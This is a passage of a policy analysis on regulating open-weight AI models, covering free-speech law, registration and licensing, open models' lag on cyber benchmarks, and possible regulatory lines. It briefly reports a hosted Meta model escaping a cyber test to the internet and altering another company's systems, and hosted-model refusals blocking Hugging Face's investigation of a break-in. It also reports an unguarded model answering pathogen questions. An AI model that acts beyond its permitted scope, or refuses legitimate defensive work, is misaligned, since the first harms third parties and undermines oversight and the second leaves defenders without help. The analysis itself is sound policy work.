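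They drew on an earlier decision, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit considered code that one programmer sends to another to be speech, but not a programmer's instructions to a computer. It still upheld the law against distributing the program because the law targeted what the program could do. A court could therefore accept that model weights are speech and still uphold restrictions on publishing them.

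Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were, how people used them or what they conveyed. The company had declined a lower court's invitation to add these details. The Third Circuit never decided whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law would be constitutional if they were. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents the ruling as a victory for gun regulation, while Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says it improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. The ruling partly supports both readings, since it recognises that code can be speech but requires the publisher to show that it is.

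Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Sixth and Third Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider function. Under *Junger*, a court considers it when deciding whether a restriction is justified. Under the Third Circuit's test, function can end a case before the government has to justify the restriction. The petition adds that a federal court in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks after the ruling.

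The Supreme Court has shown some interest in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, according to the docket. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and by early December the Court had not yet said whether it would take the case. The Court could take it only to settle a separate dispute over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

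### Whether weights are speech

Weights fit none of the older cases neatly. Bernstein's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a trained reader could follow it. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights, printed as code at 3,000 characters a page, would fill about a billion pages, and reading them all would reveal almost nothing about what the model can say. The weights also result from training, so nobody wrote them.

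Trevino and Nikolich (2026) consider whether weights count as protected expression in *Securing the Weights*. Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, argues that there is no general First Amendment right to publish them. The five factors mostly support that view. Weights resemble object code more than source code, people download them mainly to run them, and uploading them gives a machine the means to perform a task. The comparison with an aeronautical chart also fits, because users rely on both without following the reasoning that went into them.

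The opposing case begins with scientific communication. A research group that publishes a model with a paper lets others check its claims, repeat its tests and study the model's internal workings. Researchers do examine weights directly, using software that looks for patterns in the numbers. Publishing the weights may be the most precise way to explain a result to them, which was the reason the *Bernstein* judges gave for protecting source code. Rozenshtein reports that a comment to the US government led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on the source-code cases to warn that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

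Another argument is that a model can carry its developer's expression, because developers decide what it should refuse, which values it should express and how it should talk. Defense Distributed's petition cites Justice Barrett's remark, in a 2024 case about social media, that an algorithm may simply carry out people's expressive choices. Someone who trains a model to argue for a political position has a reasonable claim to be expressing something through it, but the claim is much weaker for a hobbyist who only compresses another developer's weights.

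Coleman's presentation to Kentucky legislators, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), compares AI to the printing press and includes developers, users, sharers and listeners among those the First Amendment protects. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using open models. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. By the same logic, a law that singled out language models could burden the writing people do with them. But newspapers still pay ordinary taxes and follow the fire code, so a general safety rule for dangerous software would be easier to defend.

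Weights also do nothing until somebody loads them into a program. Defense Distributed similarly says its gun files "do not self-execute". This is a weak argument for protection. Source code needs another program to run too, but the courts that protected it did so because people can read it. A file that people cannot read without a machine has a weaker claim.

Courts will most likely treat some releases as speech and others not. A university that publishes weights alongside a paper for other researchers to study has a good case under either the Third Circuit's test or the Sixth Circuit's. A company that uploads a finished coding model for businesses to run has a poor case under the Third Circuit's test and an uncertain one under *Junger*, which concerned only source code. A court could therefore uphold a law that covers everyone who publishes weights but forbid officials to apply it to particular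 publishers.

### Three duties under these tests

If weights are not speech, the First Amendment adds almost no protection, and the government needs only a reasonable basis for whatever it requires. The table shows what would probably happen if weights are speech.

| Duty | Likely result if weights are speech | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Notification with a link to the model | Probably valid | The encryption email rule, which no court tested |
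| Confidential registration of large developers | Probably valid | The allowance for commercial activity in *Thomas* and *Watchtower* |
| Confidential registration of everyone who publishes weights | Doubtful | *Bonta* and *Watchtower* |
| Licence to publish | Invalid without strict safeguards and strong evidence | *Bernstein* and *Freedman* |

**Notification.** A rule that only requires publishers to email officials when they release a model gives officials no chance to refuse or delay the release, and it can let publishers stay pseudonymous. The main objection would be compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A link to the model reveals little, but requiring a detailed description would make the objection more serious. California already requires developers to publish summaries of their training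 data. LawAI reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law, and that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it but warned that xAI might still win its First Amendment claim. The case is on appeal. Cases like this one will matter more to a notification rule the more information it requires beyond a link.

**Confidential registration.** The registers in New York and Illinois cover only large companies, which sell products, already file their names with many agencies, and have no tradition of anonymity to defend. Judges would probably see these registers as ordinary business regulation, close to the fundraising that the Court distinguished from speech in *Thomas*. A register of everyone who uploads weights would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because it would cover unpaid authors, artists and dissidents, and most of the models on it would pose no serious danger.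 The Court struck down the ordinances in *Talley* and *Watchtower* for the same mismatch between the people covered and the harm targeted, and it struck down the donor-disclosure rule in *Bonta* even though the state was supposed to keep the list confidential.

The government would have one good answer to *Bonta*. California knew which charities it regulated and could have demanded donor names later from any it investigated. An uploader with a throwaway account may leave nobody to question, so someone would have to collect the name in advance. This argument would be strongest for a narrow rule, such as one covering models trained to imitate real people. A law that left the names with hosting platforms until a court ordered disclosure would stand a better chance than a single government list, though publishers could still object that the state had forced the platforms to collect them.

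Precedent weighs most heavily against requiring a licence to publish. The system in *Bernstein* failed because it gave officials no clear standard or firm deadline and did not require them to justify their decisions to a judge. Congress could correct these faults by defining the dangerous capabilities, giving officials a fixed number of days to test a model, letting the release go ahead if they missed the deadline, and making them prove their case in court. Vagle also calls for free-speech protections in any licensing system. A licence based only on measurable capabilities, and not on the opinions a model expressed, might also qualify for a more lenient standard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed permits for large events in parks without the full *Freedman* safeguards because the permits did not depend on what people intended to say.

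Even with good procedure, the government would need evidence of harm. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In 1979 a judge found that an article about how a hydrogen bomb works met a similar standard, and he temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing it. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The case is an unusually close parallel to open weights because the danger was technical and the order could not stop the information from spreading.

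Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. A government defending a licence requirement now could point to far more capable models. But a court would still ask how much a particular release added to what people could already download, and whether a licence requirement could keep such a model out of circulation when a foreign laboratory might publish a similar one. The requirement would be most likely to survive if it covered only models that testers had shown to give expert help with weapons, and would have almost no chance if it covered all weights.

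### Freedom of expression in Europe

European judges would spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to software. In *Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt v. Hungary* (2020), the authorities had fined a political party for releasing a phone app that let voters anonymously post photographs of their ballot papers. The Court ruled for the party because Hungarian law had not made it clear enough that the app was unlawful.

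Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments may restrict expression if a clear law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the restriction is proportionate. The Convention expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, and it does not ban prior restraint, although judges examine it with particular care. In *Gawęda v. Poland* (2002), Polish courts had refused to register the titles of two periodicals because they considered the titles untrue to reality. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the law was too vague for a publisher to predict such a refusal, but it did not condemn registration itself.

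Anonymity also has weaker protection in Europe than in the United States. Germany requires commercial websites to display their operator's name and address, and American courts might well strike down a law that imposed the same duty on political speakers. The European Court of Human Rights still recognises the value of anonymity. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), it found that Austrian courts had wrongly ordered a newspaper to identify people who had posted political comments on its website, without weighing the commenters' interests against those of the politicians who had complained.

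Under this approach, a confidential register with a clear purpose and disclosure by court order would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge, perhaps even if it covered individuals. Requiring hundreds of thousands of people who publish harmless models to register would still be hard to justify as proportionate. A licence for the most dangerous models would be possible in principle if the law specified which models it covered and gave the publisher a prompt hearing before a judge.

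## How long verification helps when open models catch up

Even a lawful, well-run check on a hosted model's customers may protect people for only a few months. Once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone OpenAI or Anthropic has turned away can download it and use it without showing identification. This substitution argument is the main reason to doubt that customer verification can do much by itself.

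An identity check on a hosted model mainly delays access if the people a provider refuses look for a replacement, a comparable open model is soon released, and they can run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get the same capabilities without the safeguards.

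An identity check guards whatever the newest hosted models can do that open models cannot yet do, so its value depends on how wide that gap is. As hosted models improve, the check covers their new capabilities too.

### How far open models trail

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model whose scores an open model matches, then count the time between the two releases. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks. It was therefore about six months behind in overall ability and about four months behind on cyber tasks.

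Other evaluators have found gaps in the same range. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on the group's newer cyber index.

| Evaluator and date | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
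| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

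The cyber gap is narrower than the six to ten months AISI measured for open models from the first nine months of 2025. The overall gap has not clearly narrowed, as Epoch AI already estimated it at around three months in October 2025. None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

The most detailed comparison is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two governments' testers released four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models did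 so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

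The simulated network is easier than a real one. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route through it. The testers also ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Still, the results leave little doubt that it was well behind in July.

The lead over GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August, was smaller. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos, and CAISI estimated that it was around four months behind the leading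 American systems. In July AISI had cautioned that its four-to-seven-month estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made, and GLM-5.3 came close to doing so within five months.

### Why the gap depends on the task

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single measure of the gap between open and closed models hides which abilities the open ones have gained. For example, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found flaws slightly more often than Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 84.5% against 83.8%. GLM-5.3 scored much lower at turning a flaw into a working attack, at 54.4% against 78.0%. Someone who switches from Mythos 5 to GLM-5.3 therefore loses almost nothing when looking for weak points in a program, but a good deal when trying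 to produce a finished exploit.

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long simulated attack than on short tasks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to keep track of a long plan. The Straits Times reports that the security firm Irregular also found a large difference on long tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

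A laboratory can also choose which capabilities to catch up on. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cyber work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Distillation, by contrast, may leave a model weak in this area. The US government accuses Moonshot of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. A model trained on another model's answers will learn little about writing exploits if the other model refuses to write them. If so, refusals on a hosted model also slow its imitators, a benefit the substitution argument leaves out.

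The usual measurements overstate how useful hosted models are to an attacker. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to test their capabilities. An unverified customer gets the version with safeguards, which completed only 1.5% of OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests. An open model that is months behind may therefore already be more useful to that customer.

An open model may also be good enough for some attackers even if it trails the best hosted models. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it to and gave it access. For attackers with targets like those, the wait for a capable open model ended in July, regardless of what Mythos 5 could do by then.

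### How easily users switch

The best evidence on switching concerns businesses. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the data behind this finding. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens (the pieces of text by which providers measure and bill usage) that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A year earlier, Chinese models had less than 10% of US companies' usage there, according to an estimate cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

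OpenRouter's customers are an unusual sample because they have chosen a service that makes changing models easy. Its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so 60% is probably too high for the country as a whole. But they also leave out every business that runs an open model on its own machines. The committees warn that router data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are, and nobody knows which error is larger.

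The committees also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three said they chose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Replacing a model can take months once a company has built products on it.

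These companies moved to save money, and no provider had refused them. Their behaviour shows that open models are usable substitutes for much ordinary work, but it is weak evidence of how many criminals switch after failing an identity check. Switching should be easier for a criminal, who has no product to rebuild and no geopolitical risk to worry about. Price won't prevent switching either. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

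Some attackers already use open models. In late September and early October, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker may never have tried a hosted American model, so the case isn't evidence that identity checks push people towards open ones.

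### What a few months are worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the gap. Let h be the harm that people would do each month with a hosted model if nobody checked them, e the share of it that checks prevent, and L the number of months before a comparable open model appears. If everyone switches on the day it appears, the checks prevent

e × h × L.

Nobody has measured e or h, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose h is 100 units a month and checks stop half of it (e = 0.5). With the four-month gap that CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in cyber, the checks prevent 0.5 × 100 × 4 = 200 units. With the seven months at the top of Epoch AI's range for GLM-5.3, they prevent 350. Without checks, the harm over two years would be 2,400 units, so the checks prevent 8% to 15% of it. A perfect check (e = 1) would prevent 17% to 29%.

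Those figures are too low if some people never switch to the open model. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, so running it takes data-centre hardware or a cloud firm willing to rent it out, and a careless or unskilled offender may give up. If one in five of the people the checks stop gives up, the checks still prevent 10 units a month after the open model arrives.

| Harm prevented over two years | 4-month gap | 7-month gap |
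|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches at once | 200 | 350 |
| One in five never switches | 400 | 520 |

A head start for defenders could add about as much. Fasano and colleagues report that while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its vetted partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If fixing such vulnerabilities cut later harm by a tenth, that too would save 10 units a month. Choosing early users carefully can therefore have benefits that last after the capability has spread.

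The figures could be too high because attackers can use a weaker open model until a comparable one is released, or another hosted model with laxer checks. Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask. If defenders lose 20 units a month to refusals in the same example, the net benefit drops from 50 units a month to 30, or from 200 to 120 over a four-month gap.

### What registration and tracing could add

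The formula has no term for publisher registration. Registration can lengthen the gap, L, only if it delays a release or persuades somebody not to publish. Moonshot and Z.ai already publish under their own names, so having to register would probably not deter either of them.

A delay helps whether or not a law requires it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. In the example above, a two-week delay produces a gain of about 23 units. A licence that took three months to obtain would produce a gain of 150 if it bound every laboratory able to publish a comparable model. If it bound only one laboratory, and a foreign rival released an equivalent model a month later, the gap would grow by one month and the gain would be 50.

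This makes Chinese rules on publication more important for L than American ones, because the leading open models are Chinese. The House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could lengthen the gap far more than an American register, but Beijing would presumably impose it for its own reasons and could reverse it at any time.

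Tracing affects harm after release. If knowing who published a model prevented a share r of the monthly harm h, it would prevent r × h each month for as long as people used the model. At 1%, that is one unit a month, or 20 units over the remaining 20 months of the example, slightly less than Z.ai's two-week delay would prevent.

For cyberattacks, even 1% may be too high, because investigators in South Korea already know who made DeepSeek's models and are looking for the person who used one. Tracing the publisher helps more when the publisher did the harm, as with the model trained on a woman's photographs. But in such cases, restrictions on hosted models may never have been the obstacle, and the length of the gap between hosted and open models hardly matters.

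### Defenders whom hosted models refuse

Refusals hindered a defender in July 2026, when safeguards on hosted models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse a break-in on its systems and it turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The logs were full of the attacker's commands, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's.

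Supporters of open weights see this as proof that defenders need models nobody can switch off, and it is also an argument for customer verification. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the providers had the capability but no way to check the request. If they could have confirmed who was asking, that the logs came from Hugging Face's own machines, and why it wanted them read, they could have made a narrow exception. This explanation fits the facts, though OpenMined, a non-profit, has an interest in it because it develops technology for this kind of confirmation.

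Verification would have had to happen before the break-in, because a company can't wait days for approval during one. Small firms, however, rarely apply for special access before they need it. Even if Hugging Face had been verified, it might have preferred GLM-5.2, since sending the logs to a provider would have meant sharing evidence of its own weaknesses outside the company. Verification can therefore reduce the need for open models in security work but not remove it.

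David Sacks drew a broader lesson from the episode, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." This is the substitution argument again, applied to refusals. It is persuasive for any task on which an open model is as good, because a refusal then mostly inconveniences defenders. Sacks's own example was weaker, a developer's account of Kimi K3 fixing 15 critical bugs that American models refused to work on. Fixing bugs is a different task from attacking networks, and in July Kimi K3 was still far behind at attacking networks. A provider that followed the argument carefully would relax its refusals one task at a time, as open models caught up on each.

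### Whether open access favours defenders

If open models help defenders more than attackers, a short gap is good, and checks that prolong it do harm. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, holds roughly this view and says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai makes the related argument, reported by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, that advanced defensive tools should also go to open-source maintainers and small security teams, not just a few customers of closed models. Those teams maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, and few of them would have been on Anthropic's list of partners.

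Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The disagreement is mostly about speed. A software fix has to be written only once and can be copied for free, which favours defenders, but it protects nobody until people install it.

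Epoch AI tested that interval with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox can shorten the interval by shipping updates faster. A hospital with old equipment has less room to improve, so the balance within cybersecurity probably differs between defenders.

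Biology may be much worse for defenders. In a statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei disputed the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defences couldn't reach everyone overnight as a software update can. They would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

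Amodei presents this as a worry and wants testing before release to settle it. If he is right, most of h would come from a small chance of an enormous disaster, so even a modest e could matter a great deal while the gap lasts. But the gap would be too short for defenders to prepare. If a vaccine and the means to distribute it took two years, and the lead in biology were seven months, as in cyber, the lead would cover less than a third of that time. Checking the customers of hosted models would then delay the danger by a few months, and after that safety would depend on whether anyone had published weights that could give such help.

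## Where the line could be drawn, tested on hard cases

Identity checks on customers of hosted models lose much of their value as open models catch up, while a register of everyone who publishes weights would include hundreds of thousands of people whose models are harmless. A workable rule has to exempt some people. Existing laws and arguments made in 2026 offer five ways to decide whom to exempt, which differ in how much a person's identity matters.

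### Five candidate lines

A *service line* separates running a model for others from publishing its weights. A company that runs a model for others may have to verify its customers' identities, while someone who only uploads weights does not have to register. The rule covers only identity and requires no testing.

A *control line* places each duty on whoever can still refuse a request, monitor how people use a model, or change it. For a hosted model, that is the provider. For published weights, it is the developer until the upload, then the platform for as long as it hosts the file, along with any company that runs the model for customers. Identity checks matter where one of these parties has a continuing relationship with the person checked and can end it.

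A *capability line* covers any open or hosted model that tests show can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. A model has to be tested before the line can apply to it. Officials need to know whose model it is mainly so that they can request it for testing and report the result.

A *size line* covers developers above some level of revenue or computing power, as the New York and Illinois registers do. These developers' identities are rarely in doubt, because most of them are well known.

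A *purpose line* treats commercial publishers more strictly than people who give models away, as part of the EU's AI Act does. To apply it, officials must learn who a publisher is and how it earns money, even when the model is harmless.

### The American exemption and its critics

The voluntary review framework that the White House previewed to AI companies on August 4, 2026 draws something close to a service line, though for testing rather than identity checks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and that neither term is clearly defined. During a review of up to 30 days before release, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.

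Outsiders can't see exactly where this line is. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a process that may be classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework in September.

Officials gave no public reason for leaving out open weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which makes reviewing those safeguards rather pointless, and an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models that compete with Chinese ones. The second reason matches the stated desire of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, for the world to adopt American open-source AI.

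Lobbying may have helped. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, credits a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick the week before the preview. The meetings show that Huang had access, but not that he changed the decision. Nvidia's interest in the rules has grown since then. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. A leading seller of AI chips would then own the platform where any check on publishers would probably take place.

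The exemption may be temporary. Officials told companies at the preview that they were considering adding open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relays an August 12 Wired report that officials planned to add open models once they reached the frontier. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), puts the benchmark at the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and adds that the government had not yet published thresholds or a revised text. GLM-5.3 came close to that level within weeks, but a voluntary American programme would not have bound its developer, Z.ai.

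*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes its best argument against the exemption by comparing two Meta models. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The exemption would spare that version a review that a closed model with the same abilities could face. MacCarthy wants the same review for both, because publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to break out of a test.

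MacCarthy's answer to removable safeguards is weaker. He points out that people can also remove them from closed models through distillation or further training. But a provider can monitor who trains its hosted model and stop them, which a publisher of weights cannot do. A better answer is to test what a model can do with its safeguards off, as the British and American institutes did with leading US models. Removing the safeguards later would then reveal no abilities that the testers had not already seen.

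That also helps in judging one of MacCarthy's examples. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model's refusals were gone, but not whether the answer would have helped anyone make the virus, which is what a capability test would measure.

### Other positions

In the statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei calls for mandatory testing of models above a capability threshold, and would fully exempt less capable models developed by startups and universities. He rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open weights, partly because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

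Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain if testing slowed its open competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya addresses this conflict of interest in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It accepts that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, but still thinks a capability threshold with exemptions is the right structure, provided that AI laboratories do not set the threshold alone. It also thinks such a threshold is easier to justify in law than a rule based on openness, because regulators already assess foreseeable risk and likely harm. Anthropic's interest is therefore a good reason to watch where the threshold is set, but not to reject having one.

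Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, supports drawing the line at the hosted service, under the heading "Police the API, Not the Model". The US government accuses Moonshot of evasively accessing an American laboratory's API and using export-controlled chips, and neither alleged offence is publishing weights. The owner of an API sees new accounts, payment details and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. Stout argues that a government that restricted open models while tolerating poor API security would protect the laboratories from the results of their own failures.

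This argument is convincing about distillation, which happens through an API. It is much weaker for a published model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a person running the model at home doesn't use an API that anyone could police. Stout argues for open models on the grounds that cheap local ones may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices. That supports leaving most models alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the most capable ones can do.

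For hosted models, the Cato Institute accepts identity checks only for the few partners who get early access to a laboratory's best systems.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a voluntary bargain. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can act together against security threats such as distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Identity checks would hardly matter, because only a handful of well-known companies would sign up. The bargain would also leave out Chinese laboratories, hobbyists and any American laboratory that declined the protection.

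Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, would draw the line according to who controls what. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, he would let developers publish by default. Developers would answer for testing and release, platforms for a file's origin and integrity, companies for what their products may access, and users for deliberate misuse. He would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous.

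### Six cases

The table shows what each possible line would require in cases that are neither a typical hosted model nor a typical open download.

| Case | Service line | Control line | Capability line | Size line | Purpose line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for approved applicants | Unclear, since each customer receives a file | Developer checks applicants before sending anything | Test results decide whether applicants need checking | Duties for a large developer | Duties if applicants pay |
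| Open model on an outside host | Host verifies users | Host verifies users | Host verifies users of dangerous models | Duties follow the developer and may miss the host | Duties for a host that sells access |
| Anonymous hosted model | Provider verifies users but need not name itself | Provider and marketplace share duties | Testers can work without a name | Impossible to apply without a name | Unclear for a free preview |
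| Pseudonymous derivative | Nothing | Platform can remove it | Duties if further training added a dangerous ability | Nothing | Nothing if unpaid |
| Leaked weights | Nothing | Developer guards the weights, and platforms remove copies | Earlier tests show how urgent removal is | Duties for a large developer | Unclear |
| Foreign laboratory's release | Nothing | Domestic platforms and hosts act | Test it, and refuse hosting if it fails | Depends on revenue or computing power | Depends on whether it sells access |

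The size and purpose lines work worst, because neither a developer's revenue nor a model's price shows what the model can do. A capability rule could still use them to spare people paperwork. The other three lines also fail, but in more complicated ways.

### Weights for approved applicants

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI openness into separate parts, including source code, data, weights and system prompts. A developer can open any one part to some people and not others. For example, a laboratory that sends its weights to vetted researchers can verify who receives them, as the provider of a hosted model can verify its customers, but it loses control of each copy on delivery, as a publisher of open weights does.

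Suppose the laboratory approves 200 research groups, and each has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 groups, it is about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, but small risks add up across a long list, even when the laboratory checks each applicant carefully. A model that is too dangerous to publish should therefore go to very few recipients, and the laboratory needs to know how well they secure their computers as well as who they are.

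The laboratory could mark each copy by slightly changing some of its weights, so that a leaked file would be traceable to one recipient. Compressing or retraining the model might destroy the mark. Even so, a university with a contract and a reputation has more to lose than an anonymous downloader, so verification is a stronger deterrent here than it would be for an open release.

In many cases the laboratory can avoid the problem by giving approved applicants access to a hosted version, which it can withdraw. But a researcher who studies a model's internal workings needs the weights, and Mishcon de Reya points out that some data cannot lawfully or safely leave an organisation's premises. The firm says that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do some authorised security testing, because commercial providers refuse it. It would prefer tiered access with real accountability.

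### An open model on an outside host

When a company other than Moonshot runs Kimi K3 and sells access to it, the host, not Moonshot, sees the requests and can refuse them. Both the service line and the control line therefore require the host to verify users. This is right, because for the user, a host of Kimi K3 differs little from the provider of a closed model.

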